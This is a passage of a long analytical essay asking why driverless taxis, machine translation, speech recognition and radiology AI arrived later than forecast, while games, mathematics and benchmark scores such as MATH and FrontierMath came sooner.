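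Remote assistance can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled when a power failure hit San Francisco on December 20, 2025, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. Koopman explained that human drivers react to a blackout in different ways, while cars with the same software all react alike. Even if 98% of cars handled the dark traffic lights correctly, a fleet of 1,000 would have 20 in trouble. And 70 assistants can't promptly answer several hundred cars. He proposed a full rehearsal in San Francisco before the next big earthquake, like the emergency exercise that US airports must hold every three years.

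### Money, permits and opposition

Karpathy told Patel that Waymo had few cars because they weren't yet economical. A shortage of vehicles wasn't the reason, since in 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. In August 2025 its commercial fleet had only about 2,000 cars. That would make sense if each car lost money or if Waymo didn't yet trust the software at a larger scale, and we can't tell which from the size of the fleet.

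Empty miles make the economics worse. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles were empty in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about 1.9 miles driven for each mile with a passenger. Remote assistance adds to the cost because, as Hubbard points out, the need for it grows with miles driven, whether or not anyone is in the car. But these are costs of running a service, so they help explain why Waymo's service spread slowly more than why it opened late.

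Many investors left. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions in 2021, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022. But money was plentiful when the first forecasts failed. Investors mostly gave up after years without a product, so their departure was at least partly a result of the delay, and it then left fewer companies still trying.

The pandemic also came too late to explain the early misses, since several of Musk's dates had passed by 2020. It probably slowed growth for a while, but Waymo opened in Phoenix during it.

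Permits mattered more in California than in Arizona, which required little of companies before they could run driverless cars. Phoenix still didn't have a public driverless service until 2020, so permits can't explain much of that first delay. In August 2026 California approved a Waymo expansion covering 18 counties. Waymo said it would move into them gradually, so by then it was allowed to operate in more places than it served.

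The freeway ban was a legal barrier, but the DMV imposed it because the cars kept entering work zones. The order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but Waymo suspended freeway rides there anyway. That suggests the company shared some of the DMV's doubts, though it may also have wanted to avoid another public incident.

Public opposition is also partly a response to failures. In 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to the company. Other objections have little to do with how well the cars drive. Representative Buddy Carter, for example, cited national security among his reasons for asking the Department of Transportation to investigate Waymo's remote staff in the Philippines. Either kind of opposition can keep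 a working service out of a city, but it doesn't explain why no working service existed in the first place.

### Tesla as a comparison

Tesla avoided several of these obstacles. It builds its own cars and relies on cameras instead of lidar, which makes each car cheaper to equip. Its customers paid for most of the fleet and kept collecting driving data through the pandemic. It launched its Robotaxi service in Texas, where the rules were light. If vehicle costs, the pandemic or permits had caused most of the first delay, Tesla should have been running driverless cars early.

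Tesla's driverless service started more than five years after Waymo's, though its exact start date is unclear. In January 2026 Musk said the Austin cars had no safety monitor on board, but Futurism relays an Electrek report that employees appeared to be following them in other cars. Tesla also gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. They can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which Tesla describes as a last resort. If the video reached the operator 300 milliseconds late, a delay some researchers consider dangerous for remote driving, a car at that speed would travel about 1.3 metres before the operator saw the latest picture.

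So Tesla's delay was probably due to insufficient reliability. The comparison can't show whether its reliance on cameras was the reason, because Tesla also chose to build a system for roads everywhere, with less dependence on detailed maps. Karpathy thinks Waymo's many sensors gave it an early start and that Tesla's approach will be easier to scale. There is some support for the prediction about scaling, since Tesla spread to eight metropolitan areas within a year of removing its employees from the cars in Austin, much faster than Waymo did at first. But Tesla's zones are small, and it started with much better AI than Waymo had in 2020.

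### How much of the delay was the tail?

Poor reliability probably explains most of the six or seven years before the Phoenix service, because investors were generous, Arizona was welcoming and the pandemic arrived only at the end. But not all of the failures came from the long tail of rare situations. Uber's target in the late 2010s of one intervention every 13 miles shows that some cars were still failing in ordinary traffic, years after Waymo had given faultless demonstrations. Part of this first delay was therefore basic engineering, but no company has published the records needed to work out how much.

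For the years since 2020, the evidence that the long tail delayed Waymo is strongest on freeways. Waymo had the cars, the money and the permits, but it still had to withdraw twice in one year because of work zones. The slow growth of its city service is harder to explain, because high costs and caution about rare failures would both have kept the fleet small. The two are also linked through remote assistance, since every situation the software can't handle adds to labour costs. Separating them would require Waymo's cost per ride and its internal failure logs, which it doesn't publish. On present evidence, cost could have mattered as much as the long tail since 2020, but it is unlikely to have mattered as much before then.

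## Did translation, speech recognition and radiology follow the same course?

Translation followed much the same course as driverless cars. A striking demonstration came with a forecast of three to five years, but it then took decades to handle the sentences that the demonstration left out. Speech recognition became useful to many people well before it worked for everyone. Radiology fits the pattern least. Software can now help radiologists find more cancers with less work, but hospitals still want more radiologists, partly because reading scans is only part of their job.

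### Translation: 250 words and six rules

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer translating Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine almost immediately printed results such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, calls it probably the most influential publicity that machine translation has ever had.

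The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, and the program used number codes to choose between them. The stem *ugl-*, for instance, could mean "coal" or "angle". The program printed "angle" if the next ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule swapped neighbouring words, so *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general".

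Most of the sixty or so sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as statements that starch or alcohol is produced from potatoes. Journalists preferred to quote the twenty or so on other subjects. Hutchins concludes that the developers wrote dictionary entries and codes for these twenty or so specially for the demonstration. None of the Russian sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. In the terms used for self-driving cars, the system's operating domain was little wider than the list of sentences it translated that day.

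Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machine translation in important fields of several languages might well be achieved "five, perhaps three, years hence", or between 1957 and 1959. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd also expected a machine designed for translating to be ready in three to five years, according to a press text from the time reproduced by Hutchins (1994).

Another newspaper reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though Hutchins doesn't know whether this came from Dostert. That estimate implies that an eightyfold increase in vocabulary would need only about 17 times as many rules. This could be true only if most rules also worked for new sentences, and they didn't. When Georgetown received a large grant in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned the approach.

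As with some of the forecasts for driverless cars, many specialists were less impressed than the public. Other translation groups dismissed the demonstration at the time and disliked what they saw as research conducted through newspapers. Dostert also had a reason to sound confident, because he wanted funding for Georgetown, which Hutchins thinks was probably his more important aim.

### The box in the pen

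Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, gave the best-known explanation of what remained hard. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses a passage in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Many languages use different words for a writing pen and a playpen, so a translator has to know which is meant.

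An English reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel attributed this to the reader's knowledge of how big these things usually are. A toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and nothing in the passage states this.

The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the early research on machine translation, had argued that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands the world being described, so looking at more of the text doesn't help a program that lacks this understanding.

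Word associations don't help either. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the pen is for writing, while in "The inkstand was in the pen", it is an enclosure. A program that chose the meaning of "pen" because "inkstand" was nearby would choose the same meaning both times and get one sentence wrong.

When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, Bar-Hillel said this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He pointed out that someone who knows there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when needed instead of storing them all, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same in ordinary circumstances.

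He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they occurred sometimes, a translation service that promised human quality would need a person to correct its output, just as a car that sometimes makes mistakes needs a driver to supervise it. He also warned that the person might not notice the mistake. If a Russian word has the same English meaning in almost every chemistry paper, a specialised dictionary will supply that meaning in the exceptional paper too, producing a sentence that makes sense but is wrong.

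Bar-Hillel also explained why the work looked closer to completion than it was. By his estimate, a Russian sentence of twenty words might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and people were impressed by the prospect of cutting these to about eighty. If the starting number is 30,000, that removes 99.7% of the possibilities. But eighty renderings still means about four words with three possible translations each, and choosing between those translations was the difficult part.

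Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a term he took from earlier authors for the assumption that if 80% of a job is done, the rest will take a quarter of the effort already spent. He expected the rest to take many times that effort, and a few per cent to remain permanently out of reach. He wrote this 25 years before the ninety-ninety rule appeared in Bentley's column.

### ALPAC and the long wait

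The agencies paying for the research eventually asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to review it. In a text for the committee, Pierce (1965) defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human translation or editing. By that definition, he wrote, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". He cited the Georgetown project's attempt to produce useful output after eight years of work.

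ALPAC (1966) recommended studying language itself and using machines to improve human translation. Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that only a few US institutions still had machine translation projects.

The committee was right about the immediate prospects, but Hutchins thinks it misused the 1954 demonstration. It noted that the 1954 sentences had needed no editing, while the later Georgetown systems' output did. The early sentences were good only because the developers had built the program around them. But the comparison made the project look as if it had gone backwards, which helped to make people too pessimistic after the demonstration had first made them too optimistic.

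Machine translation first became useful in a narrow domain. From 1977, a Canadian system called METEO translated weather forecasts from English into French, a task with a small vocabulary and very repetitive sentences. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began offering free translation of ordinary web pages, though the quality was often poor. The later of Dostert's dates, 1959, was about 18 years too early for one narrow field and 38 years too early for a general public service.

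### Human parity and whole documents

In March 2018, a Microsoft team claimed to have matched professional translators in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018). Bilingual judges scored translated news sentences one at a time, and the scores for the best systems were not significantly different from those for professional translations.

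A few months later, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They asked professional translators to compare the same machine output with human translations. The translators had no significant preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but when they saw whole documents, they preferred the human version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%, with the rest ties. On fluency, they preferred the human version even for single sentences.

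A translation can render the same name in two different ways or get wrong who "she" refers to, and nobody will notice by reading one sentence alone. Longer texts also give a system more chances to fail, just as a ten-mile ride does compared with a one-mile ride. If 98% of sentences are correct and errors are independent, only about 55% of thirty-sentence documents will be free of errors.

### Where translation stands now

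The field's main annual test takes place at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). People now judge the translations in the context of the whole document, and the test uses texts originally written in the source language, because translated source texts can distort the results. For most language pairs in 2025, professional translators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that included them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as the human translation in ten pairs.

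| Language pair, WMT 2025 | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The scores aren't comparable between languages, because the judges and systems differ. The Maasai result also shows that a machine can come out ahead without translating well, since the judges gave every translation a very low score, including the human one. The judges also often disagreed with each other.

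Machines seem to have overtaken the human translations in WMT evaluations quite recently. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at evaluations in which experts had marked the errors in both machine and human translations. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. The experts found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair.

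Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that he and a growing minority were fairly certain that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. He was right about what made translation hard and about the near future, but too confident that the difficulty was permanent. Language models trained on enormous amounts of text have since acquired something close to the universal encyclopedia that he dismissed.

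Beating the human translations at WMT is a weaker achievement than it sounds. Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals produced these translations, but did not necessarily edit them as thoroughly as a published novel or a sworn legal translation would be. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machines now surpass human translations on accuracy, but also that different scoring methods produce inconsistent rankings.

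The amount of editing may make a large difference. For its 2026 test, WMT (2026) encouraged its human translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. In the automatic ranking described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), human post-editing had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. An automatic judge may have preferences that people don't share, and the paper leaves that question to the official human evaluation. If people agree with the ranking, the best translations in 2026 still come from a machine followed by a human editor, as Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960.

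### The sentences that still fail

Researchers have had to look for harder tests. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes the older WMT24++ test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems and says the 2026 WMT texts are much more difficult.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that current systems get wrong. An example was accepted only if at least eight of ten automatic translations failed and a human translation passed. One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses.

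The example resembles Bar-Hillel's box in the pen. Nothing in the sentence states that the nurses are men, so the translator has to infer it from who can hold a men's record. These models would almost certainly answer correctly if asked who can hold one, but they failed to use that information here and chose the more common translation of "nurse". This is closer to the failure Bar-Hillel expected from specialised dictionaries than to a missing encyclopedia entry.

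Zouhar and colleagues chose difficult examples, so failures on them don't show how often a typical user gets a bad translation. The researchers suggest that typical users may still distrust machine translation, because one serious error can be enough to lose their trust. The WMT results also suggest that good systems can be unreliable. For most passages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but even the best system for a language often scored below 90.

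Automatic scoring can also hide serious errors. Many scoring programs compare a machine translation with a human reference translation, so Kim and colleagues corrupted the references, for instance by replacing one painter's name with another's. A sound program should then give the machine translation a lower score. Two older programs instead gave a higher score at least 95% of the time, and the two most robust programs still did so about a quarter of the time. A developer who relied on these scores could easily miss a system that gets names wrong.

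### Speech recognition: parity on one set of telephone calls

In 2025, the hardest texts to translate at WMT were transcripts of speech. The best system for English to Estonian scored 96.8 on fiction but 71.0 on speech. Kocmi and colleagues think this is probably because the systems were translating automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. That is perhaps surprising, since Microsoft had claimed human parity in speech recognition nine years earlier.

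In 1997 Bill Gates predicted that within ten years speech recognition would be good enough to become a standard part of using a computer. In 2007 nearly everyone was still typing. Apple brought its voice assistant Siri to the iPhone in 2011, so the forecast was probably a few years too early, depending on how good speech recognition has to be to count as a "standard part".

The parity claims came from tests on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Researchers measure word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers.

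Five months later, researchers at IBM disputed the human figure. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported a word error rate of only 5.1% for more careful human transcribers. IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5%, so by this standard no system had yet reached parity. The two companies' human figures differed more for calls between friends and relatives, where Microsoft reported an error rate of 11.3% and IBM reported 6.8%. In August 2017, Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on the Switchboard calls. As with Waymo's injury rates, the size of a machine's advantage depends a great deal on which humans it is compared with.

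The more important limit was the choice of recordings. Each caller on Switchboard speaks into their own telephone, usually without much noise. In 2018 the CHiME-5 research competition used recordings of real dinner parties, with microphones placed around the room and guests talking over each other. The best entry had a word error rate of about 46%, roughly nine times the rate Microsoft had reached on Switchboard a year earlier.

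Accents and dialects also caused recognition errors. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when speakers from both groups said the same short phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar couldn't explain it. The researchers suggested that the companies hadn't trained their systems on enough speech by Black Americans.

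Unlike the strange events in the long tail of driving, the speech of the tens of millions of Black Americans is common, but it was rare in the training data. Averaging over the developers' own test recordings then made a common failure look unusual. Collecting more varied speech is a more direct remedy than waiting for strange events on the road.

Newer systems make far fewer mistakes of this sort, but they can make a less obvious kind. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found that OpenAI's Whisper transcription system invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. A 1% failure rate, or two nines, is good enough for meeting notes that somebody will check. It is much less acceptable in a hospital, where an invented sentence might end up in a patient's record and would look as fluent as the rest. While preparing the WMT25 recordings,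 Kocmi and colleagues also had to switch to an older version of Whisper when the newer one invented text.

People used speech recognition despite its errors because they could choose where to rely on it. Someone dictating a text message can see a mistake and correct it in seconds. Because users did this themselves, companies didn't have to pay anyone to check the output, and they could sell the software long before it could transcribe conversation at a dinner party.

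### Radiology: Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years (by 2021), then added that it might take ten (by 2026).

He had good grounds for thinking that image models would improve quickly, but early results often came from testing a model on scans from the same hospitals that had supplied its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on X-rays from a third institution, Indiana University.

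On new X-rays from the two institutions that supplied its training data, the network gave a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher pneumonia score than one without it 93.1% of the time. On X-rays from Indiana, it did so 81.5% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also found part of the reason. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH, and a network could identify which institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Guessing "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai X-ray and "no pneumonia" for every NIH one would have scored 86.1% on the same measure. So the network could score well by recognising the hospital, which didn't help with X-rays from Indiana.

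This problem is similar to moving a driverless car to a new city, but it is harder to notice because a network that has learnt the wrong clue keeps producing high-confidence scores, whereas a car that can't cope with local roads may stop in the street. Rare diseases are a more familiar kind of long tail. Liu and Feng call them one critical reason why some IBM health products, including the cancer-treatment adviser Watson for Oncology, did less well than expected.

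### What happened in breast screening

Some of the best evidence for AI in radiology comes from breast screening, where the task is narrow and radiologists look at many similar images. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores.

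Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in The Lancet Digital Health that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method. It needed 44% fewer readings and had about the same rate of false alarms. The trial's final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, gave some reassurance that the extra cancers weren't just harmless ones that never needed treatment. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This met the trial's goal of showing that the AI group did no worse on this measure.

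This is a substantial success, but it doesn't show that the software could work alone, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Screening also suits AI unusually well because the radiologist is looking for one disease in a standard set of views, whereas a hospital patient might have almost anything.

General-purpose AI models, however, did much worse than radiologists on a test of unusual cases. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) gave fifty difficult scans to radiologists, trainees and the models. The radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. But two months later, the same group reported about 51% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which put it ahead of the trainees, and companies have released much stronger models since. The cases were also chosen for their difficulty, so these scores are weak evidence of everyday accuracy.

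Hinton's five-year forecast about accuracy was therefore too early. At ten years, it is partly right if "better than radiologists" refers to particular tasks, such as sorting mammograms by risk. His advice to stop training radiologists was worse. Radiology training in the United States takes about five years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have reduced the supply of new radiologists from about 2021.

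Demand for radiologists was still high in 2025. According to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025), US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average. US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by then, so a lack of products doesn't explain the demand.

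### Automating a task and replacing a job

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In 2016 he had drawn a conclusion about a job from a claim about one task, reading scans, and that conclusion doesn't follow even if the claim is true.

Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, talk to patients, perform biopsies and teach. Mousa cites a study of three Vancouver hospitals where radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If software reduced that work by 44%, as it did for mammogram screening in Sweden, it would free about 16% of their time. That estimate is probably optimistic, because few other kinds of scan are as uniform as mammograms. If the amount of work grew by 4%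 a year, an illustrative figure, the growth would use up the saving in four to five years.

The software may also increase demand for scans, since doctors can order more of them if they become faster and cheaper to read. Rules and insurance matter too, because a hospital needs somebody who is legally responsible for a diagnosis, and a company selling an image model usually doesn't want that responsibility.

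AI could still reduce the number of radiologists' jobs. Image models can't do radiologists' other tasks, but general-purpose models can already draft reports and answer questions about them, so they may take over some of the remaining 64%. Even if they don't, software that freed a third of every radiologist's time would reduce the number needed if demand stayed the same. The shortage in 2025 shows that this hadn't happened by then.

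The long tail was the main difficulty in translation and speech recognition. The systems were doing the right task from the start but could not handle unusual sentences, speakers and rooms. In radiology, a forecast of fewer radiologists could have failed even if the software had read every scan correctly, because reading scans is only part of the job. Driverless taxis are closer to translation, because driving is most of a taxi driver's job. A car that could handle every rare situation would leave some work for cleaners and remote assistants, but very little for a driver.

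## Where did AI finish a task sooner than forecast?

AI has beaten forecasts mainly in games, mathematics and written tests. On some tests it went from failing almost every question to answering almost every one correctly in little more than a year, without the slow final stage seen in driverless cars and translation. These cases show that AI doesn't always arrive later than forecast. They are weaker evidence that the last rare errors have become easy to eliminate, because people consider a test finished at success rates too low for running a driverless taxi service.

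### Go and protein structure

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need another hundred years to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years when Wired asked him. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. The win came about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed and about eighty years earlier than Hut had suggested.

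AlphaGo's developers had an advantage that no car company has, because their program could play millions of games against itself and the rules of Go determined who won each one. In the tail model's terms, they could increase exposure by adding computers, so even a hundredfold increase for one more nine of reliability might be affordable.

Protein structure prediction also improved suddenly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence. A regular contest called CASP tests such predictions against shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. Many biologists were astonished, but astonishment isn't a dated forecast, so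 this case, unlike Go, can't show that a forecast was too late.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

The best-documented case of AI reaching a score sooner than forecast comes from a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group launched in August 2021. Professional forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and a little over 50% by 2025. Google released a result of 50.3% on the day the 2022 forecast fell due.

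The miss for 2022 would have been much smaller if Google had waited a day, so its size was partly luck. But forecasters with more time and freedom also underestimated progress. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group's forecast gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring higher in 2026 than it actually did in 2022. Steinhardt himself had thought the contest's forecasts were too optimistic.

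The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. They expected 57.1%, and AI reached about 68%. They somewhat underestimated progress on a video test. Progress was slower than they expected on the fourth test, which measured whether software could still recognise images deliberately altered to fool it. This was the only one of the four tests designed to find a system's failures.

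The MATH result is strong evidence against the claim that forecasters always name dates that are too early. It is weaker evidence about the last nines of reliability, since 50.3% is below even the first nine (90%). The best models were above 90% by November 2024, so getting from 50.3% to 90% took less than two and a half years.

A year's experience also helped with forecasting. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the next MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own new forecast, and the next MMLU result at the 66th.

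### What later panels expected

Larger panels have made similar mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave a 21.4% probability to the score AI later reached on MATH, 25% to the one on MMLU and 43.5% to the one on QuALITY, a reading test. Superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. All three results depended on the same improvement in language models, so, like Christiano's dozen bets on driverless taxis, they are not fully independent pieces of evidence.

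The International Mathematical Olympiad was a bigger surprise. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI gold-medal performance by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal performances in July 2025. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the result had surprised people at the company too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*.

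A more recent forecast may have put the date too late. In February 2026, FRI published a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events, by 2028. In July, FRI claimed that AI had matched them.

This example is open to doubt. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that FRI's summary left out much of what the panel had said, though Good Judgment sells superforecasts and has an interest in the answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) makes a more specific objection. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current prediction-market price on some questions. Of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 scored worse than that price, and none scored reliably better. A program could therefore beat most of the field on those questions by copying the price.

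Forecasts made only a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey and found that the median forecasts were mostly about right, although they were about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress.)

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too low. At first she also concluded that AI had disproved her prediction about getting a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

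### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. No model could solve more than 2% of them when Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the set in November 2024 (*FrontierMath*). Epoch later added Tier 4, a group of 50 research-level problems that each condensed several weeks of a mathematician's work.

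Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). AI World quotes the mathematician Igor Pak as saying that some FrontierMath problems would be solved within five or ten years but that others might take fifty.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
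|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The January score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the next from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said previous attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

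The available results don't suggest that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage on FrontierMath, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. Epoch kept 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of those, compared with 25% of the problems OpenAI could see. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

The jump from 38% to 83% partly reflects a change in the problem set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. If no correct solution to those 19 could have earned a point, the highest possible score on the old set was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved about 60% of the sound problems (arithmetic). Progress would then have been steadier than the table suggests, but still very fast.

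Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in a similar way. In this test, the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The best systems scored about 3% in the spring of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 95.0% for Astra and roughly 90% for each of three models from its competitor Anthropic.

Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games. OpenAI reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for Astra, but it ran Astra with two changed settings. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard setup, still about eight times Sol's score.

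Progress has been slower on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions on a very wide range of subjects. When it came out in January 2025, leading models answered fewer than one in ten correctly. The best score in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison was 65.0%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with tools, while Astra got 57.2%. The failure rate had fallen from about 90% to 35%, or less than half a nine in twenty months. Some of the remaining 35% may be out of reach for any system because the official answers may be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the chemistry and biology questions.

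### False ceilings

Faulty questions can make a benchmark seem to have a long tail. Suppose the grader marks every correct answer wrong on 5% of the questions. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% on the sound questions makes a tenth as many errors on them, but its score rises by less than a percentage point and stays below 95%. Someone who sees only the scores would think that progress had nearly stopped.

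This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the program, so they rejected other programs that worked.

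That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If a model could not pass any of them honestly, its score would level off at about 84%. A higher score could then mean that the model had seen the expected solutions during training. OpenAI encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too.

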